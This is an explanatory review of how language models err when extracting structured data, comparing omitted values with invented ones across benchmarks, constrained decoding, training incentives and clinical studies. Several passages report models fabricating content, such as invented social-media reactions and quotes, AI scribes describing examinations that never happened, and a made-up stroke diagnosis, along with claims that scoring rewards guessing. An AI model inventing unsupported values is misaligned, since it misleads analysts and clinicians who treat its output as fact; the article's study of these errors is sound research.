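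Seven models were scored on 864 artificial examples. The text contained the value in 445 of them and did not in the other 419, where the correct answer was a blank. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did best, finding 97.8% of the values and correctly leaving the field empty in 99.5% of the examples without one. All seven models omitted a value that was present more often (2.2% to 9.8% of the time) than they filled in one that was absent (0.5% to 4.0%). This is evidence that omissions can be more frequent even when each error rate is calculated only over the examples where that error is possible.

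There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The misses include wrong values as well as omissions. The paper also mentions 21 false positives for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although 0.5% of 419 is only two. One false positive it prints is "Cannot be determined" where the right answer was "Score 3", which is closer to an omission. The artificial examples were also easier than real reports, on which the same model found only 87.7% of the values. One blank was a field heading followed by "Some other free text", which gives a model little reason to enter anything, whereas a real pathology report contains many measurements that a model could enter in the wrong field.

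A scoring formula can leave out inventions even when the reference is complete. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) uses as its primary measure the share of fields in the reference answer that a model got exactly right. Extra fields do not affect that share, although some of the benchmark's other measures penalise them. Andreozzi and colleagues likewise calculate the precision of individual fields only on the 171 passages with an event, so the hazards, dates and places that a model entered for the other 46 do not lower it.

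Counting every extra field as an invention would overstate how often models invent them. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a study of noisy scanned documents, points out that an extra field may be unsupported, or it may hold real information that the annotators never labelled.

Omissions can also go uncounted, especially when a language model does the checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models as judges of clinical notes from which the researchers had removed facts. The best set-ups caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions. The notes had no structured fields, so the result may not carry over to tables. It also does not undermine the count by Li and colleagues, who gave their model judge the reference value for each field. That judge agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 900 sampled fields.

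### The balance differs between documents and fields

Forms and long lists seem to produce opposite errors. Zhang and colleagues say the characteristic failure on dense forms, which have many labels, checkboxes and empty spaces, is to invent a value for a blank field. On long documents, models drop whole records. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, scored an F1 of 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50, mostly because it stopped before the end of the list. On an invoice with 2,000 lines, one such failure could omit thousands of values, enough to outnumber the invented ones in a pooled count.

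Even a single model can make different errors more often on similar material. In *ArticleMiner*, most of the Claude Sonnet model's errors on one set of tables were omitted values, but on two other sets, extra values made up 57% and 60% of its errors.

The differences between fields in one schema can be just as large. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how a language model extracted ten fields from 202 older animal studies at the drug company Roche. The model did very well on fields that reports state in a standard way. It found every value for whether the animals had an anaesthetic before blood collection, but its precision was only 73%. For an anaesthetic before death, recall was 99% and precision 72%. An average over all ten fields would make the model look reliable in these two columns, where more than a quarter of the entries were wrong.

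Some omissions come from the software used with a model. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports an audit of company filings from which four models had extracted loan covenants, the conditions that a borrower must meet, such as a maximum level of debt. Most errors were omissions. Of 220 sampled filings for which none of the models had recorded a numerical threshold, 16 contained one. A rule in the software shared by all four models caused all 16 omissions, so replacing one model with another would not have recovered any of the missing thresholds.

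## Why do models fill a field they have no evidence for?

Models sometimes fill a field because the form requires an answer. GPT-5.5 rarely invents an answer to an unanswerable question when it can reply in prose, but in one test it did so every time the answer had to go into a required field. Required fields don't explain every case, because many smaller models also invent answers in prose, and some fill in fields they are allowed to leave blank. Researchers have also suggested that training rewards guessing, that models fall back on what similar documents usually contain, and that they have trouble noticing when something is missing.

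### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models inputs that could not answer the question. One set consisted of forty social media posts, each with counts such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Any specific answer was an invention, so a simple program could score the JSON answers. (Another language model scored the prose.)

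Each model answered in three formats:

- free text of two to four sentences;
- JSON with an escape value, which was "insufficient evidence" for enums and null for other fields;
- JSON with required fields and no escape value, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The table shows how often each model invented a reaction. Most figures come from 40 trials.

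| Model | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
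| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the format matters, because only the format changed. The model invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers, and never when it had an escape value. With required fields, it invented one all 40 times, reporting opinion as "mixed" and listing themes from replies it had not been given.

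The first nine models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They too invented a reaction 100% of the time when the fields were required, but eight of the nine had already done so in at least 82% of their prose answers, so requiring the fields could not make them much worse. Most of the nine ignored an escape value, but Gemma 4 26B used it often enough to lower its rate to 60%, so Usman's conclusion that open-weight models ignore it is too broad.

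The three Claude models behaved very differently. With required fields, Haiku invented a reaction 0% of the time because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet filled in the form and invented a reaction 90% of the time, with or without an escape value. Usman argues that training, not size, determines whether a model resists. The results show that a larger model is not always more careful than a smaller one, but the test did not vary the training, so it cannot show which part of the training made the difference.

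### Enums and free strings

Usman's second set consisted of twenty customer-support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or could use an escape value, but it invented something in all 20 trials with required fields.

Most of those inventions were in the customer sentiment field, an enum. GPT-5.5 made up a value for it in all 20 trials, for example by entering "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It made up entries in the list of complaints in three trials, and it never made up a customer quote. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available" there, but the enum didn't allow such a remark.

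None of the Claude models invented anything about the customers. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, and Opus reported insufficient data in a small JSON record it designed itself. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the Claude models were not refusing all such forms. Sonnet's rate was 90% on the posts and 0% on the tickets, so a rate measured on one kind of document may not hold for another.

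All the inputs were synthetic, in English, and on only two subjects. Usman, the sole author, expects the same behaviour with medical records and incident reports but has not tested them. The four commercial models ran inside their makers' command-line tools, which may have added instructions that Usman could not see. These models are no longer the newest, so the rates may have changed.

### Does it help to tell the model not to guess?

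An instruction not to guess seems to work much better when models answer in free text than when they must fill a required field. Usman told models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models). It stopped Phi-4's inventions completely, but Phi-4 broke the schema by returning null in every field. Opus invented little even without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so these results are rough.

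*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a one-sentence instruction prevented most unsupported claims in two models' prose answers. The models answered three-part questions, on subjects such as visas and university admission, from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say where it did not cover the question, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, or to 2% and 9% according to a stricter judge model.

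Llama 3.1 8B therefore followed this kind of instruction in prose but not when the output had required fields. The format may not be the only reason, since the tasks and the wording also differed.

The errors that remained in Mohammadi's test were mostly overstatements. For example, a model was given material that included "many job sites prohibit bots" and reduced this to a flat "No". The same error would be more likely in a field that accepts only yes or no, because it has no option for "many".

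### Constrained decoding on a three-value enum

In the main PhantomFill test the prompt asked for JSON but no software enforced it, which is why Haiku could refuse in prose. Constrained decoding takes that option away. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop that runs once for every token:

1. The software works out which tokens the schema permits next.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which amounts to a probability.
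3. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 100%.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and starts again.

Suppose a model is filling in the severity field for the outbreak report, which gave no severity, and the schema allows only "mild", "moderate" and "severe". The probabilities below are made up, and each label counts as one token.

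| Next token | Model's own probability | Null not permitted | Null permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| mild | 6% | 60% | 6% |
| moderate | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| severe | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The three permitted labels have a combined probability of 10%, so the software divides each label's probability by 0.10. "Mild" is still twice as likely as "moderate", but a blank, which had a probability of 90%, is no longer possible. The software must output a label, which will most often be "mild", or always "mild" if it picks the most likely token every time. The finished record doesn't show that the model had given a blank a much higher probability than any label.

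The same arithmetic can improve accuracy when the report does give a severity. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens never makes the correct answer less likely, provided that the schema permits that answer and everything else stays the same:

probability of the correct answer after blocking = its original probability ÷ Z

Here Z is the permitted tokens' share of probability before blocking, multiplied over all the tokens of the answer. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the result. If "mild" is correct, its probability rises from 6% to 60%. But if the correct entry is a blank and the schema does not permit one, the probability of a correct answer falls from 90% to zero. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails when the schema excludes the correct answer. A required enum without an escape value excludes it whenever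 the source doesn't provide the information.

### Does enforcing a format lower accuracy?

When the question does have an answer, asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy more than enforcing it does. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the format was requested but not enforced.

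Nguyen and colleagues re-examined the question in October 2026 with eleven open-weight models. They too found that the prompt and the output format caused most of the loss. When both stayed the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output. Geng and colleagues had earlier found gains of up to about four points with Llama 3.1 8B. All these tests used reasoning or writing tasks with simple output formats, so they give little direct evidence about extraction.

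Ferguson and colleagues did test extraction, and their results look much worse for constrained decoding, which is supposed to guarantee valid output. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, extracted data from 35 documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's constrained decoding. The share of attempts that produced a valid record fell from 51% (107 of 210) to 37% (77 of 210).

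Much of this fall happened because providers rejected a schema before the model read any documents. Providers support only some features of JSON Schema and may reject a schema that is large or complicated. All three rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid records when it was in the prompt. Those 26 account for most of the net loss of 30.

The effect on content was mixed. Ferguson and colleagues counted how many fields each model got right, with an invalid record scoring zero:

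| Model | Credit agreements, prompted | Credit agreements, enforced | Research papers, prompted | Research papers, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |

Ferguson and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell when the schema was enforced, and suggest that keeping to the schema may compete with reading the document. But the test included only ten agreements, and two invalid records would have lowered the score by about as much. On research papers, both GPT models did far better with enforcement. All their failures in the prompted test were empty responses, so enforcement may simply have made them return a record more often.

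Enforcing the schema therefore has no consistent effect on accuracy when the source contains the answer. It does the clearest harm when a field should be left blank but the schema does not allow it.

### The escape value that five models did not use

Blocked tokens are not the only cause of invented labels, because models can still invent them when a blank is permitted. In the severity example, adding null to the list restores its probability to 90%. But an escape value did not help when Usman tested five open-weight models under constrained decoding: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The models invented a reaction to the posts in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value in the enums, and in 100% with one for every field.

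In 40 trials each, none of the five models used the escape value, "insufficient evidence", for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Qwen used it nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times, always for the level of controversy. Typically in these cases, the model gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, made up a quote for the reaction and entered "insufficient evidence" only for the controversy.

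Usman infers that the models noticed the escape value and used it only where doing so had no downside. That could be true of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, but the other three never used it in any field, so it may not have affected their output at all. A simpler explanation may lie in how constrained decoding works. The software can only rescale the model's own probabilities, and these five models had invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers. If a model gives null a probability of 2%, permitting null leaves it at 2%. This doesn't explain why these models give a blank such a low probability.

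### Training that rewards a guess

One proposed cause is how developers score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, compares models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and a blank earns zero, so a student with any chance of guessing correctly should guess.

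Guessing is especially worthwhile under this rule when the field is an enum. A random choice among three severity levels scores a third of a point on average, while a random guess at someone's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point.

The same rule rewards answers that are too specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "September 30" when it knows only that the date was in autumn. The honest answer, "autumn", would get no credit. An over-specific label such as "child under 5" could arise the same way if training gives no credit for "child".

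Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and a random choice among three severities loses a third of a point on average.

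Some extraction benchmarks, like that of Zhang and colleagues, avoid this flaw by giving credit for a correct blank. But when the document does give a value, they score a blank no better than a wrong guess, which can still favour guessing if the model is unsure whether there is a value. Suppose a smudged form has a 70% chance of giving a severity, and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being correct. The guess scores 0.4 points on average and a blank scores 0.3, so guessing is the better strategy even though the guess is probably wrong.

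The argument depends on developers tuning their models to do well on such benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof and a survey of scoring rules, but they do not compare models trained under different rules. Scoring alone also cannot explain GPT-5.5's results, because the same model declined to answer when replying in prose but invented an answer when filling a required field. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a schema as a strict requirement and honesty about missing evidence as a weaker preference, so the model follows the schema when the two conflict. This fits GPT-5.5, but it is an inference from the model's behaviour. Haiku's refusals show that not every model puts the schema first.

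### What such documents usually contain

A model may also fill a gap with what similar documents in its training data usually say. For example, "frustrated" is a reasonable guess about a customer who has already made contact three times. Similarly, *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of models that read images of documents, reports that when somebody had covered up a value on a form, models sometimes entered one anyway with apparent confidence.

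Mohammadi's results are consistent with this explanation, but they do not separate it from other explanations. The reference material often suggested a conclusion it did not support. In one case, it included the facts that a family had paid a health surcharge and that all its members had the same entitlement to care, but not what the payment covered. A model that told the family their healthcare was free might have remembered the rule or drawn that conclusion from the material.

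Prior knowledge is a weaker explanation when the text does give an answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave two open-weight models questions they could answer correctly on their own, along with a text that contained a wrong answer. The models were free to use their own knowledge, but they mostly repeated the text, so they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time.

Other experiments differ on how strong this tendency is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models ignored the document about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The earlier study swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, while the later one used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. In both, the document contained an alternative to the answer the model already had. A document that doesn't mention severity contains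 no alternative, so prior knowledge probably has more influence on unsupported labels than on wrong values.

### Noticing that something is missing

To leave a field blank for the right reason, a model has to recognise that the value is not there. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A short computer program could have solved the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 had 49.3%.

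The models found added lines far more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, all three models they tested scored about 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it produces each token. The model can attend to a line that was added but not to one that was deleted. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The improvement supports the hypothesis but does not prove it, since a marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

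The test covers only deleted text, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Unlike in the test, a model extracting data has no complete original to compare with the document. It has to search the document for a severity and conclude that there is none.

Models are fairly good at recognizing blank boxes on paper forms, which are easier to notice than information missing from a paragraph. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), most models correctly identified at least 85% of the empty fields on handwritten medical forms. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 93% and filled in the other 7%.

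In *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 correctly wrote in prose that it had no replies to read, but it still filled in the required field. A failure to detect missing input therefore cannot explain its inventions.

### Do omitted labels have a different cause?

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that invention and omission do not both depend on a single threshold of confidence in models that describe images. If they did, a model with less confidence in its evidence would be expected to leave more fields blank and invent fewer labels. In one example, a person is holding a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains one, even though a map of its attention shows that it had focused on the right spot. Si and colleagues conclude that the model had registered the spoon but had too little confidence in what it saw to report it.

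One explanation for fabrication is that some things often appear together in the training data. When a model was shown a toilet and asked whether there was a sink, it wrongly said there was, apparently because bathrooms usually contain both. A model might similarly enter a typical severity for an outbreak when the source doesn't give one.

Si and colleagues also report that an existing method for reducing both errors made the model overlook fewer objects but invent many more. They take this as evidence that the errors have separate causes, but lowering a single threshold for answering "yes" would also reduce omissions and increase inventions. The spoon and the sink are better evidence, though they are individual examples. The main experiments used a small image model that answered yes-or-no questions, so the findings are only suggestive for text extraction.

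Some omissions in text extraction clearly have a separate cause, the length of the output. When Ferguson and colleagues put the schema in the prompt, GPT-5 returned valid records for all ten credit agreements, whose records needed about 900 tokens each. It returned valid records for only three of the other 25 documents, whose records needed between about 3,000 and 25,000 tokens, and nothing usable for the remaining 22. Doubt about individual values is unlikely to explain the loss of a whole record, especially as the credit agreements were by far the longest documents to read.

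## Why would an invented label cost more than an empty field, and when does it not?

Suppose a model enters "mild" as the severity for an outbreak report that gives none, and leaves the setting blank although the report mentions a village fete. The argument that "mild" is the more harmful error has three premises. An analyst can see an empty field but not that a label is invented. Someone who sees a gap can look up the value or choose a method that allows for missing data. People treat an unnoticed error as fact. These premises hold for many tables, but each depends on conditions that a given project may not meet.

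### Are blanks easier to notice than inventions?

Empty fields are easy to find in a table with one row per report, but false entries can be hard to find even with the documents at hand. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a language model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted 40 cells whose contents the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support. The planted errors most like invented labels were four random passages of text, and the model caught one of them.

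Omissions become harder to spot than inventions when the output has no fixed fields. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gave model judges the transcript of a consultation and two clinical notes, one flawless and one with a single planted error. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would get 50%.

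*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in lists of acceptable answers. Models reviewing the lists caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After the researchers subtracted the rate at which the models objected to lists with nothing wrong, the ratio fell to about three to one (30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions). Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can challenge an entry that is on the page but has to think of a missing one first.

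Human reviewers may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges* cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

The judge models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A schema is a similar list made in advance, so a blank under "setting" is easy to notice. The schema doesn't help when a model drops a whole record, because an outbreak with no row has no empty cells to count.

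### How much work does it take to repair a blank?

A visible blank is not yet a visible error, because the blank may be correct. Someone has to reread the document to find out, and the number of documents they must reread depends on how many blanks are correct. Take the earlier example of a model that omits 10% of the values in its documents and fills 40% of the fields that should stay empty, with 1,000 fields in each set of documents:

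| | Mostly filled documents | Mostly blank documents |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cells in the finished table | 150 | 450 |
| Omitted labels among them | 90 | 30 |
| Blanks to check for each omission found | 1.7 | 15 |
| Filled cells in the finished table | 850 | 550 |
| Invented labels among them | 40 | 280 |
| Filled cells to check for each invention found | 21 | 2 |

When documents are mostly filled in, an invented label takes more work to find than an omitted one. A reviewer recovers one omitted value for every two blanks checked, but finds only one invented label for every 21 filled fields. When documents are mostly blank, the reviewer does far better to check the entries and ignore the blanks.

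Analysts can also leave the blanks in place and use a statistical method that allows for them, though the results depend on why the values are missing. They can do this only if the blanks are still in the data when the analysis begins, and the software that prepares the data often replaces them.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) handled missing values in several ways in *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*. They used a language model to extract descriptions from the records of 4,526 operations on children, then trained a second model to predict how long an operation would take. When a child's age was missing, they recovered it from the admission notes. When the weight was missing, they entered the average for children of that age. They replaced missing categories and text with null vectors, which are strings of numbers that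 represent a missing value.

A null vector can still be recognisable as a gap. When a blank is filled with an average weight, the prediction model cannot distinguish it from a real measurement unless another column marks it as filled in. The average may be a sensible estimate, but it hides the gap, and the blank was supposed to be the safer error because it was visible.

### Do people use unnoticed errors as facts?

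In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note still had a physical examination section that described the rash. A doctor who reads that note later has no reason to doubt that someone examined the rash.

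Inventions like these are hard to question because they resemble what a real note would contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* similarly describes plausible diagnoses and symptoms that nobody had discussed.

Slides from the US National Academies trace how one such error could spread. The note feeds the patient's problem list and disease registries, and the next AI summary draws on the old note and presents the error as confirmed history. The error in the slides' example is an omission. A scribe leaves out a symptom, a physician signs the note within five seconds, and every system that draws on the record lacks the symptom. The slides offer no measurements, but the example exposes a weakness in the argument that an invented label does more harm than an empty field. A reader who finds no mention of chest pain may conclude that the patient had none, unless something in the record marks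 the information as unknown.

Either error can also be harmless. If nobody uses the severity column, an invented "mild" costs nothing.

### Can visibility alone make inventions costlier?

Suppose each error does 10 units of harm if nobody notices it and costs 1 unit to repair if somebody does. Reviewers notice 10% of the invented labels and 90% of the omitted ones. The expected costs are:

invented label = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

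omitted label = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

The invented label costs almost five times as much, although the two errors are equally harmful when nobody notices them. The whole difference comes from the detection rates, so other rates can remove or reverse it:

| Situation | Inventions noticed | Omissions noticed | Cost of an invention | Cost of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with explicit nulls | 10% | 90% | 9.1 | 1.9 |
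| Physicians reviewing prose | 30% | 30% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Model judge reviewing prose | 50% | 10% | 5.5 | 9.1 |

The rates are illustrative, but those for prose roughly match the evidence. The best of the eight judges in *LLM Judges* caught 51.3% of the errors in a set of physician-labelled clinical texts, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of flawless notes. The two sets of texts differ, so the comparison is approximate.

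The calculation also leaves out the effort of searching. In the mostly blank table above, a reviewer would check 15 blanks to recover one omitted value. If each check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm, the search takes 15 units of effort to prevent 10 units of harm. A sensible project would skip the search, and each omission would then do the full 10 units of harm.

### When should a model leave a field blank?

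A model that has found a candidate label can enter it or leave the field blank. Which choice is cheaper on average depends on four numbers:

- p, the probability that the candidate label is right;
- q, the probability that the source holds a value for the field;
- W, the cost of a wrong entry;
- E, the cost of an omission.

There are three possibilities:

| | Probability | Cost of filling the field | Cost of leaving it blank |
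|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the candidate | p | 0 | E |
| The source gives a different value | q − p | W | E |
| The source gives no value | 1 − q | W | 0 |

Adding up each column gives an expected cost of (1 − p)W for filling the field and qE for leaving it blank. The model should therefore fill the field only if

(1 − p)W < qE

Suppose a candidate label has a 50% chance of being right, the source has a 60% chance of holding a value, and a wrong entry does five times as much harm as an omission (W = 5, E = 1). Filling the field does 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units of harm on average and leaving it blank does 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model should leave it blank. If an omission does five times as much harm as a wrong entry (W = 1, E = 5), filling the field does 0.5 units and leaving it blank does 3, so the model should enter the label even though it is as likely to be wrong as right. With these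 probabilities, the two choices do equal harm on average when a wrong entry is 1.2 times as harmful as an omission.

A candidate cannot be right unless the source holds a value, so p is never greater than q. Even if the model is certain to pick the right value whenever there is one (p = q), filling the field pays only when

q > W ÷ (W + E)

With W = 5 and E = 1, the probability must be above 83%. At 60%, no candidate is good enough, however well it fits the text. The model first has to establish that the document gives the information.

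The rule extends an older one. In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject an unclear one instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts its best guess only if

p > 1 − (cost of rejecting ÷ cost of an error)

When q = 1, the extraction rule reduces to Chow's rule, with E as the penalty for rejecting. If W = 5 and E = 1, the model should then enter a label only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Every printed character in Chow's problem has a correct reading, so rejecting one always loses something. A blank field is a better option in extraction because it may be exactly right. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for scoring models is another form of Chow's rule.

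If a schema includes broad categories, the model can use one instead of inventing a specific label or leaving the field empty. For the outbreak report, entering "child" instead of "child under 5" risks neither W nor E and loses only detail.

To apply the rule, a project can estimate p and q by checking a sample of fields against the documents. It should not take p directly from the model's output probabilities, because constrained decoding can inflate them. W and E also need separate values for each field, since a wrong drug dose and a wrong clinic name in the same record do different amounts of harm.

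### How harmful are the two errors in clinical notes?

Medicine is one of the few fields where experts have graded both errors for harm. Their grades do not agree on which is worse.

The study most favourable to the argument is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*). Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary-care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments, each using a different prompt or workflow on 25 transcripts. Two reviewers looked at every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

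| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of errors | 44% | 16.7% |

A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, which supports a higher W than E. But omissions were so much more common that they produced 3.4 times as many major errors as hallucinations did.

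The balance between hallucinations and omissions changed with the prompt. One of the two best experiments had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in its 25 notes, while the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

The hallucinations in this study include more than invented labels. Asgari and colleagues classed 43% of them as fabrications and 30% as negations, which mostly contradicted what somebody had said in the consultation. In an extraction table, such a contradiction would be a wrong value. The study, which Fox and colleagues describe as affiliated with a vendor, tested a single model from 2023.

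An emergency-department study suggests otherwise. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarise the notes from 100 visits. An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average score was 0.57.

| | Errors | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
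| Inaccuracies (the note gave the correct value) | 10 | 0.70 |
| Hallucinations (the note gave no correct value) | 48 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 64 | 0.67 |

Williams and colleagues count wrong values separately from inventions, so what they call hallucinations are close to invented labels. These had the lowest average harm score of the three error types. Many were probably harmless. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy, and in many others it added follow-up advice that suited the patient but was not in the note.

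The average is low despite one very serious error. GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage by writing that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The physician scored this error 6, the highest score in the study and about 30% of the total harm score for hallucinations. The worst omissions, each scored 4, were that the hospital's emergency stroke response had been activated and a measurement of pressure inside the eye. Because only one physician scored the errors and so few were serious, another sample of 100 visits could easily reverse the ranking.

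The two studies lead to opposite decisions under the rule. With p still at 50% and q at 60%, the model should leave the field blank if a wrong entry does more than 1.2 times as much harm as an omission. If only major errors count, the ratio is 2.6 in the figures from Asgari and colleagues, which favours a blank. In the emergency-department study, inaccuracies and hallucinations together average 0.47 for potential harm, against 0.67 for omissions. That ratio is 0.7, which favours filling the field. Both studies graded the potential harm of an error that stays uncorrected, so neither accounts for how easily somebody would notice it.

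Most of the other clinical evidence is about how often each error occurs. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. But one summary changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to a "severe" one, which could lead to the wrong treatment. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25, according to a table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*. As inventions become rarer, omissions can cause most of the total harm, even if each omission does less harm than an invention.

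Few researchers have studied harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The error counts also depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. All of these studies also graded prose that a clinician would read, and a clinician who knows the patient might spot an invented stroke that a program reading a table would miss.

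### When does an omission cost more?

**Rare and serious events.** Suppose a drug regulator uses a model to find cases of liver failure in 10,000 reports about a new medicine, and only 20 reports describe one. Missing five of them loses a quarter of the evidence. If having a pharmacist read a wrongly flagged report counts as a loss of 1 unit and missing a case counts as a loss of 100, then under the rule the regulator should flag any report with more than a 1 in 101 chance of describing a case. At a 5% chance, the flag will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but the regulator should still accept it because the average loss is 0.95 units with the flag and 5 without it.

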